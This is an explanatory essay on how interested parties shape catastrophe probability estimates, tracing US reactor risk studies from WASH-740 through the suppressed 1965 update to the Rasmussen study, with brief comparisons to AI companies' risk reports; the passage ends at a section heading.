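# Catastrophe probabilities from interested parties: reactor risk studies and AI risk estimates

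## What a catastrophe probability is and how an interest can enter it

A catastrophe probability is an estimate of how likely a technology is to cause a disaster, usually over a fixed period or per unit of use. Governments have used these estimates to regulate nuclear power stations, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now publish them for their own products. A risk estimate can be a number, such as one chance in ten thousand per year, or a verbal grade, such as "very low".

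The people best able to estimate a risk usually have an interest in the result. They hold the designs, test results and failure records, and few outsiders have had reason to learn the subject in the same depth. The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 because of that conflict, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator. Current and former employees of AI companies described a similar position in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies know a good deal about the risks of their systems that the public does not, and have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

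An interested party is a person or organization that gains or loses depending on the result of an estimate. Developers, promoting agencies, regulators, paid reviewers and campaigners are all interested parties. Excluding all their estimates would leave very few, so it matters how the estimates are produced and where an interest could bias them.

### Counting and modelling

Risk analysts commonly split risk into what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The long American argument over reactor safety was largely about how likely one event was, a core melt, in which reactor fuel overheats and melts. Engineers state its frequency per reactor-year, or one reactor operating for one year. The same rate can sound very different depending on how it is expressed. At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a single reactor would average 10,000 years between core melts. A country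 with 100 such reactors should expect about one core melt per century, and has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one during the reactors' 40-year working life.

One way to estimate a rate is to count past failures. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) give an example in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Their panel, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, was reviewing the Rasmussen study, the government's large 1975 reactor risk study. NRC staff had pointed out that operators in Germany found the emergency shutdown system of an American-designed reactor inoperable during a test. One failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience gives a rate of about 0.0015 failures per reactor-year.

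Even for this count, somebody had to decide to treat a fault found in a test as a failure and to include a German reactor. Safety engineers also want to know the chance that the system fails when it is needed. To estimate that, the panel assumed monthly tests, so that a broken system would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. The resulting figure, about 6 in 100,000 per demand, depends partly on the count and partly on a model.

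When an accident has never happened, analysts have to estimate its probability mostly from a model. The usual method is probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts break the accident into smaller failures, find a probability for each, and combine them. They draw event trees, which run forward from a first failure to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which run backward from an accident to its causes. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability is 1 in a million. The method is useful because the smaller failures happen often enough to study. In 10,000 trials, the first failure would occur about 100 times and the first two together about once, but there would be only a 1 per cent chance of seeing the whole accident.

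Multiplying failure rates gives the probability that safeguards will fail together only if their failures are independent. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that both fail because a crew maintained both incorrectly. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once, and multiplying the pumps' separate failure rates would give a figure far too low. In the 1960s an AEC contractor modelled the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident as between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower end, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a catastrophic accident. Bartel calls the numbers "impossibly optimistic" and reports that the AEC attributed the problem to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

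A modelled probability can still be useful. Lewis and colleagues remark that nobody needs to toss a symmetrical coin to believe that the chance of heads is one-half. They add that the closing odds at a racetrack, which are pure opinion, match the results remarkably well over the long run. But bettors can learn from the results of a great many races. The panel worried about judgements based on no experience at all, such as those about the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel.

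### What a clean record can establish

A record with no accidents in it still carries some information, and a short calculation shows how much. Let *p* be the chance of a core melt in any one reactor-year, and suppose that *n* reactor-years have passed without one. If the years are independent and the risk stays constant, the chance of so clean a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now ask how large *p* could be before the record became a one-in-twenty surprise:

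(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, for any *n* above 30, to caution them against reading too much into a complication rate of zero. After 100 operations without a disaster, a surgeon can rule out only a risk above 3 per cent at that level of confidence.

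By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years with no core melt. The rule of three gives 3/300, or 1 in 100 per reactor-year, which is an upper bound on the rate rather than an estimate of it. If the true rate had been 1 in 300, the chance of a clean record would still have been about 37 per cent. At 1 in 3,000 it would have been 90 per cent, and at one in a million almost certain, so the record was little help in distinguishing between those last two rates. Lewis and colleagues wrote that experience provided "at best an upper bound" and that anything more had to be calculated.

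The choice of *n* is also open to argument. The panel mentioned about 2,000 more reactor-years in naval vessels, "of questionable applicability". If those years also passed without a core melt, counting them would lower the ceiling to about 1 in 770. Even in this calculation, one of the simplest in the subject, a promoter of nuclear power would have reason to include the naval years and a critic would have reason to leave them out.

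It would take 30,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 300 years with 100 reactors, for experience alone to lower the upper limit on core-melt probability to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In 1978, any figure below about 1 in 100 therefore rested on a model. The Rasmussen study's figure was below the limit set by experience, but by less than a factor of 100. The panel thought the study's method was sound where the data were adequate. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented in a footnote on a point central to much of the later dispute. He doubted that anyone could apply the method to a system as complex as a reactor and be highly confident that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

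The difficulty is worse for AI, because there is no agreed unit equivalent to the reactor-year. AI developers therefore lack even an upper limit of this kind to start from when they argue, in company risk reports, how much catastrophic risk their own models pose.

### Six places where an interest can act

Getting from a thin record to a published figure takes a series of choices, and a stake can influence any of them.

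1. Someone chooses the question: the AEC's 1957 study dealt mainly with how bad an accident could be, and when an update in 1965 found still worse consequences, the agency considered adding probabilities to put them in context.
2. Analysts choose which accidents to count, and Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced by the Rasmussen study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk.
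3. Analysts also choose the inputs, which in the Rasmussen study sometimes meant deriving an entire probability distribution from a few data points.
4. Someone writes the summary, which is often all that the public and policymakers read, and the one attached to the Rasmussen study had, in the panel's words, a "generally soothing tone".
5. The sponsor decides whether to publish, and the AEC kept its 1965 update to itself, partly because of the flaws in it and partly, Bartel writes, because of its potential effect on public relations.
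6. Someone has to review the work, and a very large share of the Americans competent to review a reactor study had jobs in the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions", as the panel put it.

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall reach a similar classification by studying how tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical firms handled evidence of harm. They sort the practices into four groups: influencing what research gets done, controlling who sees it, shaping how far people trust it, and avoiding any acknowledgement of the risk. The last has no exact counterpart among the six, since a firm that never acknowledges a risk may never produce an estimate to distort. Ezell and Bucknall argue that AI developers control much of the relevant information and may have incentives to use the same practices, but this does not by itself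 show that any particular company has used them.

The risk analysis literature on bias covers some of these places better than others. In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) examine each step of building a probability model. When experts list the events to include, they tend to keep those that support a hypothesis they already favour. When they assign probabilities, their wishes can bias the numbers, and pooling judgements in a group under pressure to agree may increase that bias. The suggested remedies include using experts with opposing views and offering hypothetical bets against the outcome an expert wants. This advice concerns only what goes into the model, so even if a team followed all of it, a sponsor could still shelve the result or write a reassuring summary of it.

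### Interests in both directions

A stake often pushes a risk figure down, but it can also push it up. A developer needs a licence or customers, and a promoting agency needs the public to accept the technology, so both benefit from a low figure. A campaigner, however, uses the danger to raise money and attract attention, and a safety researcher's grants and standing depend on there being a danger to study. A firm that sells protection against a hazard also does better when people fear it.

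The makers of a technology can also gain from alarm about it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises the product's extraordinary power. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that analysts and former insiders attribute other motives to Anthropic and OpenAI: looking like the cautious leaders of the market shortly before selling shares to the public, setting the terms of their own oversight, and drawing attention away from present harms such as surveillance and the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs a council of advisers to President Trump, makes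 the accusation more broadly and speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that these stories are clearly false. He says that AI researchers with no company affiliation are about as worried as those at AI companies, and that the company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013. Some of the people giving warnings have also risked losing money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity.

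This is strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger to raise their share price. It is weaker evidence that the high figures are right. People who already believed that AI would be powerful and dangerous were presumably more likely than others to found AI companies or go into safety research, which would explain some of their agreement. A single company can also have interests in both directions, since it may benefit when the public thinks AI in general is very dangerous and its own latest model is quite safe.

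Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call such influences motivational biases, and they also find that these can raise or lower an estimate. Wishful thinking makes people expect the outcome they want. Caution makes them overstate a harm, and some environmental risk analysts do this on purpose by choosing pessimistic assumptions at each step. People who prefer one option may also raise or lower a probability to favor it. This last bias is the closest to the case of a developer assessing its own product, but they found only anecdotal evidence for it.

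They also point out that these biases need not be conscious. Software teams underestimate how long a project will take even when nobody is pressing them and they gain nothing by it. So a skewed estimate does not imply a dishonest author. The author may be dishonest and state a figure they do not believe, as when a contractor understates costs to win a bid. But selection can also skew the estimates that reach the public when every figure is honest, because a sponsor may hire analysts whose outlook it likes, or publish the reassuring study and withhold the other. Or a whole profession may share an assumption that its members have never had cause to doubt, for instance that certain safeguards fail independently.

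The Rasmussen study shows that honest work can still understate uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues called it "a conscientious and honest effort". They wrote that the specialists who estimated deaths and disease from radiation had all worked in good faith, but that the group did not span the full range of scholarly opinion, so its stated range of uncertainty was too narrow. This is weak evidence that an interest affected the estimates, because experts with nothing at stake also show this kind of overconfidence. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class it as an error of thinking, separate from the biases that come from wanting a particular answer.

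## The 1957 Brookhaven report and its unpublished update

In 1957 the AEC released the first official American estimate of the harm that an accident at a civilian power reactor could do to the public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had given the agency the duty to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Walker (1992) reports in *Containing the Atom*, an official history of reactor regulation, that the agency gave most of its attention and resources to promotion and to its third duty, nuclear weapons.

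When Senator Clinton Anderson raised the idea of a separate regulator in 1956, two senior AEC officials defended the existing arrangement. They argued that a separate regulator would have trouble hiring good engineers and would lose daily contact with the agency's laboratories. They had a point, since regulators learn a lot from the people who design and run reactors. One of the two officials, the head of the division that licensed civilian plants, had helped plan the accident study that summer.

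### A damage estimate for an insurance bill

Congress wanted the study because it was writing an insurance law. Reactor makers and utilities could not guarantee that a severe accident would never happen, and such an accident could cost far more than private insurers would cover. The insurers offered up to $60 million in coverage, much more than they had offered for any other hazard. General Electric told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, that it would stop work on a large power station in Illinois without government coverage.

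The resulting law, the Price-Anderson Act, took its name from Anderson and Representative Melvin Price. It added $500 million of government cover to the insurers' $60 million. Walker calls the $500 million "rather arbitrary". The AEC and the industry wanted unlimited cover, while some members of Congress did not want to make an open-ended commitment to plant owners. James Ramey, then the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested $500 million as a compromise. If an accident did more than $560 million of damage, the victims would have to ask Congress for the rest.

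Before acting, the committee asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how likely a major accident was and how bad it could be. The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which nine universities ran under contract to the agency. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* reached the committee in March 1957 and is better known by its document number, WASH-740.

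The AEC's interest in the result was mixed. As a promoter of nuclear power, it stood to lose from a frightening damage figure, but it also wanted the insurance bill to pass, and a small figure would have made the bill look unnecessary. Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power, charges that the agency used WASH-740 to lobby for the act and rush it through. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told the committee that the study showed the need for government cover. But Walker judges that the study had only a slight effect on the committee's deliberations, and Representative Chet Holifield used the worst case to argue against the bill, which he considered a subsidy. Nuclear Monitor has better support for its point that the $560 million was less than a tenth of the worst-case property damage.

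### How the report reached its worst case

The Brookhaven team, led by the engineer Kenneth Downes, imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. They placed it near a large body of water, about 30 miles from a major city, with the site boundary 2,000 feet from the reactor. They assumed it had run for 180 days, so it held nearly a full stock of fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium atoms.

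The team then considered three accidents. In the first, the fission products escaped from the reactor core but stayed inside the containment building, so nobody outside was likely to be hurt. In the second, the most volatile products and 1 per cent of the strontium got out, and between 2 and 900 people received a lethal dose. In the third, half of all the fission products escaped into the air.

For the accidents that released radioactivity, the harm depended heavily on the weather. The team calculated results for dry and rainy conditions, by day and by night, under two assumptions about the size of the radioactive particles. The best-known figures are the highest results. Even with half the fission products in the air, the results ranged from 0 to 3,400 deaths, 0 to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to about $7 billion in property damage.

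Where the evidence was poor, the team chose values they thought were pessimistic. They still declined to call the result an upper limit, because some combinations of bad weather and other bad luck could do more damage.

### Why the authors would not calculate a probability

The report concluded that the probability of a major accident was "exceedingly low", but did not say how low. Reactors had run since 1942 with a very good safety record, but the record was too short to support a statistical estimate. The report also considered breaking an accident down into separate factors and combining their probabilities, which is roughly what the Rasmussen study tried to do in the 1970s. It listed factors that raised or lowered the risk, but found no dependable way to put numbers on them. For example, containment buildings made a release less likely, while years of radiation might weaken the metal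 of the reactor in ways that nobody yet understood.

The only remaining source of estimates was expert opinion. Bartel reports that some experts refused to give a figure because doing so would lend credence to the idea that one could be found. Others guessed that an accident that badly damaged the core but released nothing from the reactor vessel had a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. For a large release outside the containment building, their guesses ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The authors warned that these numbers had no demonstrable basis in fact. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes their view that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability.

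They did make one calculation with the guesses, which they described as highly speculative. It took the most pessimistic figure for a large release and assumed 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident:

100 reactors × 1/100,000 per year × 3,000 deaths = 3 deaths per year.

For any one American, this came to about a one in 50 million chance of death per year, compared with one in 5,000 for car accidents. The small average of three deaths a year represents 3,000 deaths about once in a thousand years. If the team had used the most optimistic guess, the result would have been 10,000 times smaller.

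### The update of 1964 and 1965

The government's authority to cover new plants was due to expire in August 1967. In 1963 a New Jersey utility asked whether the act would protect a plant still under construction on that date, and the AEC proposed a short amendment to settle the question. The coal industry and its allies in Congress used the amendment to ask why taxpayers had to insure plants that were supposed to be safe. During a hearing on the amendment, Holifield casually asked Ramey, who had since become an AEC commissioner, whether the agency would update the Brookhaven study, and Ramey said it would.

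This was a mistake from the agency's point of view. Bartel writes that Frank Pittman, who ran the AEC's reactor research, had already told the committee that an update would have to apply the same methods and data to larger reactors, and so might give worse results.

Downes again led the work at Brookhaven. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired a steering committee of agency officials, as he had in 1957. At its first meeting, in August 1964, the committee agreed to be as objective as possible and to avoid both "over-pessimism", which might turn the public against nuclear energy, and "under-pessimism", which might look like a whitewash. Some members expected better results than in 1957, because engineers had learned a good deal about reactors and added new safety systems.

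The results were much worse. The new study assumed a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, five to ten times as much as the reactor in the old study, with correspondingly more fission products. In the worst case, the core melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment building. Downes told the committee that such an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania. One estimate put the deaths at up to 45,000.

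Several officials tried to get a different answer. Stanley Szawlewicz, whose division promoted civilian reactors, proposed that the team study "reasonable accidents" instead of the worst one. A safety specialist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory complained that the team had ignored experiments there whose results would lower the estimated release. Downes replied to such objections that the mitigating effects were unproven, insignificant or liable to fail. David Okrent, who represented the AEC's outside safety advisers, grumbled that his colleagues on the steering committee seemed to hope some other group would supply "optimistic probabilities".

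The AEC wanted a hypothetical accident serious enough to justify insurance but not so serious that it would frighten anyone. It was legitimate to ask what would happen if the safety systems worked. But Walker points out that with an intact containment building, the harm outside the plant would probably have been so small that Congress might have doubted the need to extend Price-Anderson.

Beck hoped that a low probability would put the damage in context, and hired the Planning Research Corporation to find one. Its analysts looked at 1,500 reactor-years of American operation and were 95 per cent confident that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year. This matches the rule of three, since 3/1,500 is 1/500. Their total is much larger than the 300 reactor-years that the Lewis panel credited to large commercial reactors in 1978 because they counted many types of plant.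 The analysts believed that the true risk was lower but lacked the data to show it. Wellock notes that at 1 in 500, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year.

A second estimate, which mixed failure data with judgement, went as low as 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless. Beck nevertheless mentioned a figure of perhaps one in a billion in a draft on probability, but also warned there that cracks and corrosion found at several plants could have led to serious accidents.

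### From 45,000 deaths to a two-page letter

Brookhaven then decided to omit deaths and injuries because the estimates were so uncertain and would provoke an emotional reaction. In December 1964 Beck proposed two reports, a short one in general terms and a detailed one to follow some months later. Brookhaven's draft of the first, finished in January 1965, contained no damage figures. It stated only that the damage would be no less than in WASH-740 and "conceivably" could be "substantially greater". For the second report, the team saved its estimates of $17 billion in damage and significant contamination over 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres.

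Beck showed the drafts to a reactor safety committee at the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body. Its chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the results meant that nobody should build more reactors. Downes said no, but added that they showed the need for "complete reliance" on engineered safeguards. Vann then recommended sending Congress a brief statement while other experts re-examined the work. At a meeting of the American Nuclear Society in February, many delegates wanted the AEC to abandon the update.

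The five commissioners who ran the AEC heard about the problem only in March. They leaned towards Vann's suggestion, but one of them, John Palfrey, argued for publication. The AEC was then considering reactors in cities, and Palfrey pointed out that it would be asking millions of city dwellers to live with a risk that the companies building and running the reactors refused to bear. Withholding the Brookhaven work would make the agency look even worse.

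Palfrey lost the argument and went along with the decision. On 18 June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter after showing Holifield a draft. The letter said that a major accident was even less likely than in 1957 but could have greater consequences, and that both points strengthened the case for extending Price-Anderson. Congress soon extended the act for ten years.

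The AEC also tried to keep the study's existence quiet. Ramey persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to write about it. When David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". That reply could be defended only because the drafts had never become a final report. Pesonen did not believe it, and that October he wrote in *The Nation* accusing the agency of suppression.

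The coal industry had the strongest commercial reason to expose the study, but in the spring of 1965 it had reached an informal understanding with the AEC. Coal's representatives would stop attacking nuclear power over safety, and the agency would stop attacking coal over air pollution. The public therefore could not count on a rival industry to reveal the figures. Walker could not establish whether the AEC had the Brookhaven study in mind when it made the deal.

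### How the update came out

The update stayed unpublished for eight years. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, a critic of the AEC's weapons tests, asked for it in 1970, and the agency refused but promised a new study. The update became public in 1973, though accounts differ on how it was released.

Nuclear Monitor credits a freedom-of-information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, an article on the group's website, describes a leak to the group in 1973, but says that the leaked document was WASH-740 itself and that the AEC had kept it secret since 1957. WASH-740 cannot have been secret all that time, because Strauss discussed it at a congressional hearing in 1957 and Pesonen reviewed its findings in *The Nation* in 1965.

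Wellock, the NRC's official historian, gives the most reliable account. Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue for the update, and the AEC's leaders concluded they had no choice but to release it. This account is compatible with a freedom-of-information request, since Cherry could have sued over a refusal, but not with a leak.

The released figures need some care because they are working figures from an unfinished study and do not fit together well. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the usual figures of 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. That is about 13 times the deaths in WASH-740 but less than 2.5 times the property damage. Yet in December 1964 the Brookhaven team had spoken of consequences 40 to 100 times worse.

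### Misleading figures or suppressed ones

The AEC's best reason for withholding the update was that a worst case means little without a probability. By the study's figures, if every catastrophe killed 45,000 people and catastrophes happened at the ceiling of 1 in 500 per reactor-year, each reactor would kill an average of 90 people a year. At one in a billion, it would kill an average of one person every 22,000 years. These estimates differ by a factor of two million, and nobody in 1965 could say where between them the true figure lay.

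The agency also had good reason to think that people would quote the damage estimates and leave out the qualifications, as they had with WASH-740. According to Time magazine, that report's figures had probably done more to turn people against nuclear plants than any other argument. Walker adds that the update contained no major advance in method, so scientists lost little by not seeing it.

But the AEC had known no more about the probability in 1957, and it had published then. It could have published the update in 1965 too, with Beck's draft on probability beside the damage estimates. The fear of misleading people also doesn't explain why the agency consulted the industry about the drafts while telling a member of the public that there was no report. The critics are right to call this suppression. Walker, who had reason to be kind to the NRC's predecessor, finds the agency's worries understandable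 but its decision "inept as well as ill-advised", and concludes that its commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program".

The agency's interest had much less effect on the calculation. AEC officials spent months pressing for milder assumptions, but Brookhaven, which depended on the AEC for its contract, kept the severe ones. This makes it hard to believe that anyone biased the damage estimates downwards. The estimates could still be too high, because Downes had defined the worst case as the most pessimistic one that nobody could disprove.

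When a promoter produces a figure that damages its own case, the figure is usually good evidence, because the promoter had reason to prefer a lower one. This argument is weaker than it looks for WASH-740, because in 1957 the AEC needed the prospect of a serious accident to justify the insurance bill. It works better for the update's estimate of 45,000 deaths. By 1965 the AEC could argue for insurance by saying only that the consequences might be worse than the 1957 estimate, as Seaborg's letter did, so releasing the larger figure could only hurt it.

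## The Rasmussen study of 1975: how the number was built

The AEC first gave the new accident study it had promised Senator Gravel to its regulatory staff, who had a budget of about $200,000 and dozens of licence applications to deal with. Wellock reports that they made no progress. In August 1972 the AEC's chairman told the Joint Committee that the agency had begun an in-house study. Its stated purpose was to help the AEC advise Congress on extending or changing the Price-Anderson Act, according to a policy statement that Hendrie (1979), a later NRC chairman, sent to Congress.

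The AEC also wanted to restore its reputation. Its general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the study would "bury WASH-740", as a staff member put it in his notes. The AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, expected it to show that existing reactor designs were far more cautious than necessary. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an NRC blog post, some officials hoped to prove reactors safe by comparing core melts with natural disasters and other industrial accidents. Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was pressing the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements.

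The AEC chose an outsider to lead the study, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen warned at the start that the result would be imprecise. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who planned the work with him, also had doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

Commissioner Ramey, who remembered the trouble over the Brookhaven update, did not want Rasmussen to estimate deaths until he had shown that accidents were improbable. According to Wellock, Ramey gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, and the figure was based mostly on judgement. That September, almost a year before the draft appeared, he told the Joint Committee that he expected his report to be "fairly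 favorable" to nuclear power.

### Who did the work

About 60 people worked on the study over three years, and it cost the government about $4 million, according to the NRC's final report, *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). About ten of them were AEC employees, including Saul Levine, who ran the project from day to day because Rasmussen was only a part-time consultant. The others came from universities, national laboratories and companies such as Boeing, which supplied specialists in fault trees. Most of the work took place at AEC headquarters.

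The Rasmussen study describes itself as independent. Rasmussen reported directly to the commissioners, who provided money and a general charter and, according to the study, gave no other direction. This is hard to reconcile with Wellock's account, which says that Ramey micromanaged many aspects of the study, including staff assignments, and added a section comparing nuclear power with everyday risks. Ramey left the commission in the summer of 1973, before the team had done most of its calculations. The commission therefore had considerable influence over the study's scope and presentation, but there is no sign that any commissioner altered a probability.

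The NRC took over the study when it replaced the AEC in January 1975, and published the final report that October. Unlike the AEC, the new agency had no duty to promote nuclear power, but it had an interest in the result because it now regulated the plants the AEC had licensed.

### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail. Surry 1 in Virginia was a pressurized water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania was a boiling water reactor, in which the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel. The team chose them because each was the largest plant of its type about to start up.

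The fission products in a reactor's fuel keep producing heat after the reactor is switched off. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel eventually melts. The team looked at two ways this could happen. In the first, a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or another part breaks, the cooling water escapes, and the emergency cooling system then fails. The second begins with a transient, which is any event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as a power cut. The core can then melt if the reactor fails to shut down or if the systems that remove the remaining heat fail.

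The team had planned to use only fault trees but found them poor at showing how the safety systems affect one another, so they added event trees, adapted from the decision trees that businesses use. The NRC report illustrates the two methods with a broken pipe and a loss of electricity. The example below is a smaller version with mostly invented numbers.

Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. To build the event tree, an analyst lists the systems that could still protect the core, in the order the plant would need them. This example has only two, the electricity supply and an emergency pump. Each system gets a fork, with one branch for success and one for failure. Two forks would normally give four paths, but the pump cannot run without electricity, so only three are possible.

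The analyst uses a fault tree to calculate the probability at each fork. The analyst starts from the loss of electricity and works backward to its causes. The plant needs alternating current to drive the pump and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either stops the pump, so the analyst joins the two failures with an "or" gate and adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. Alternating current can come from the public grid or from diesel generators at the plant. It is lost only if both fail, so the analyst joins these failures with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities. If the grid fails 1 time in 50 and the generators 1 time in 20, alternating current fails 1 time in 1,000. If direct current also fails 1 time in 1,000, the plant loses its electricity 2 times in 1,000.

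Finally, suppose that the pump fails 1 time in 100 even when it has power. Multiplying along each path gives these results:

| Electricity | Emergency pump | Outcome | Expected number in 1 million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Core stays cool | 988 |
| Works | Fails | Core melts | 10 |
| Fails | Cannot run | Core melts | 2 |

The total is 12 core melts in a million reactor-years, or about 1 in 83,000 per reactor-year. The real trees contained thousands of paths.

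### When safeguards fail together

The obvious way to make this imaginary plant safer is to add a second pump. If each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a maintenance mistake. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The other 95 per cent of failures are still independent, so the chance that they coincide is (0.95 × 0.01)², or about 0.0001. The total chance that both pumps fail is about 0.0006, roughly six times what it would be if all failures were independent.

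If the shared causes disable every pump, the chance of losing them all would stay at about 5 in 10,000 even with a third pump or more. If the pumps failed only independently, a third would cut the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

The pumps in the example also share an electricity supply. With two pumps and 5 per cent of pump failures shared, pump failures cause about 0.6 core melts in a million reactor-years and power failures cause another 2, for a total of 2.6. An analyst who treated the pumps as fully independent and forgot the electricity supply would predict 0.1, which is 26 times too low, even though each multiplication would be correct.

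The team knew that earlier analysts had made errors of this kind and often predicted failure rates far lower than those seen in practice. The team called common-cause failures "common mode" failures and considered them the most uncertain part of the study. They built known dependencies into the trees and looked for cases in which one operator or one maintenance job could disable several parts. They also calculated how much difference any remaining shared failures could make, and re-examined the systems where the difference was large.

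This was a serious attempt, and it found that in many systems human error and maintenance contributed more to the chance of failure than equipment breakdowns did. The AEC's regulatory staff (1974), who reviewed the draft, praised the team's treatment of shared failures but wanted it to explicitly include design and manufacturing errors. Such an error could put the same defect into every pump of a given model, and careful maintenance would not make their failures independent.

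### The data and the result

The trees needed a failure rate for every part, and a few hundred reactor-years of operation had not produced enough breakdowns to estimate most of these rates. The team therefore borrowed figures from other industries, including coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants. They raised the rates for equipment that would have to work in the heat and radiation of an accident.

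Many of these rates were very uncertain, with the range for a single part typically spanning a factor of 10 or 100, and in a few cases 1,000. To see how this affected a whole system, Rasmussen's team used the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each part's range and recalculates the result. The team argued that errors of a factor of ten or more were acceptable in risk estimates when the probabilities were very small. This is reasonable if the only question is whether core melts are rarer than plane crashes, but less reasonable if somebody wants to use the central figure to decide how many core melts to expect.

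That central figure was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, the chance of a core melt would be 1 in 200 each year. The NRC report puts the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of 5 in either direction, which would give a range for core melts from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

If 100 reactors each run for 40 years, the chance of at least one core melt is about 18 per cent at the central figure, 4 per cent at the bottom of the range and 63 per cent at the top. Commercial reactors of the two types had operated for about 200 reactor-years with no core melt, which was far too short a record to narrow the range.

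The AEC's regulatory staff also complained that the draft gave no basis for the uncertainty range around its final risk figures, although the team had calculated uncertainty in detail for individual accident paths. The Lewis Committee later concluded that the study's error bands were too narrow.

### What would follow a core melt

WASH-740 had concentrated on very severe accidents. Rasmussen's team instead tried to work out the whole range of consequences and the probability of each. They used 140,000 combinations of the size of the radioactive release, the weather and the number of people exposed. The weather records came from six sites and the population figures from the census. The team assumed that people living downwind within about 25 miles would leave, and based the speed of evacuation on records of real evacuations.

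The study estimated that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. The containment building would eventually fail, but usually because the molten fuel had melted through the floor, and the soil underneath would trap most of the radioactivity. The most likely result was less than one death and less than $1 million of damage to other people's property.

Worse accidents were possible but much rarer. The team put the chance of an accident with at least 1,000 early deaths (those within about a year) at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. The worst accident they reported would cause 3,300 early deaths and had a chance of about 1 in a billion. That toll is close to the 3,400 deaths in WASH-740, although the new study dealt with much larger reactors, and far below the 45,000 in the unpublished update.

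### From two reactors to 100

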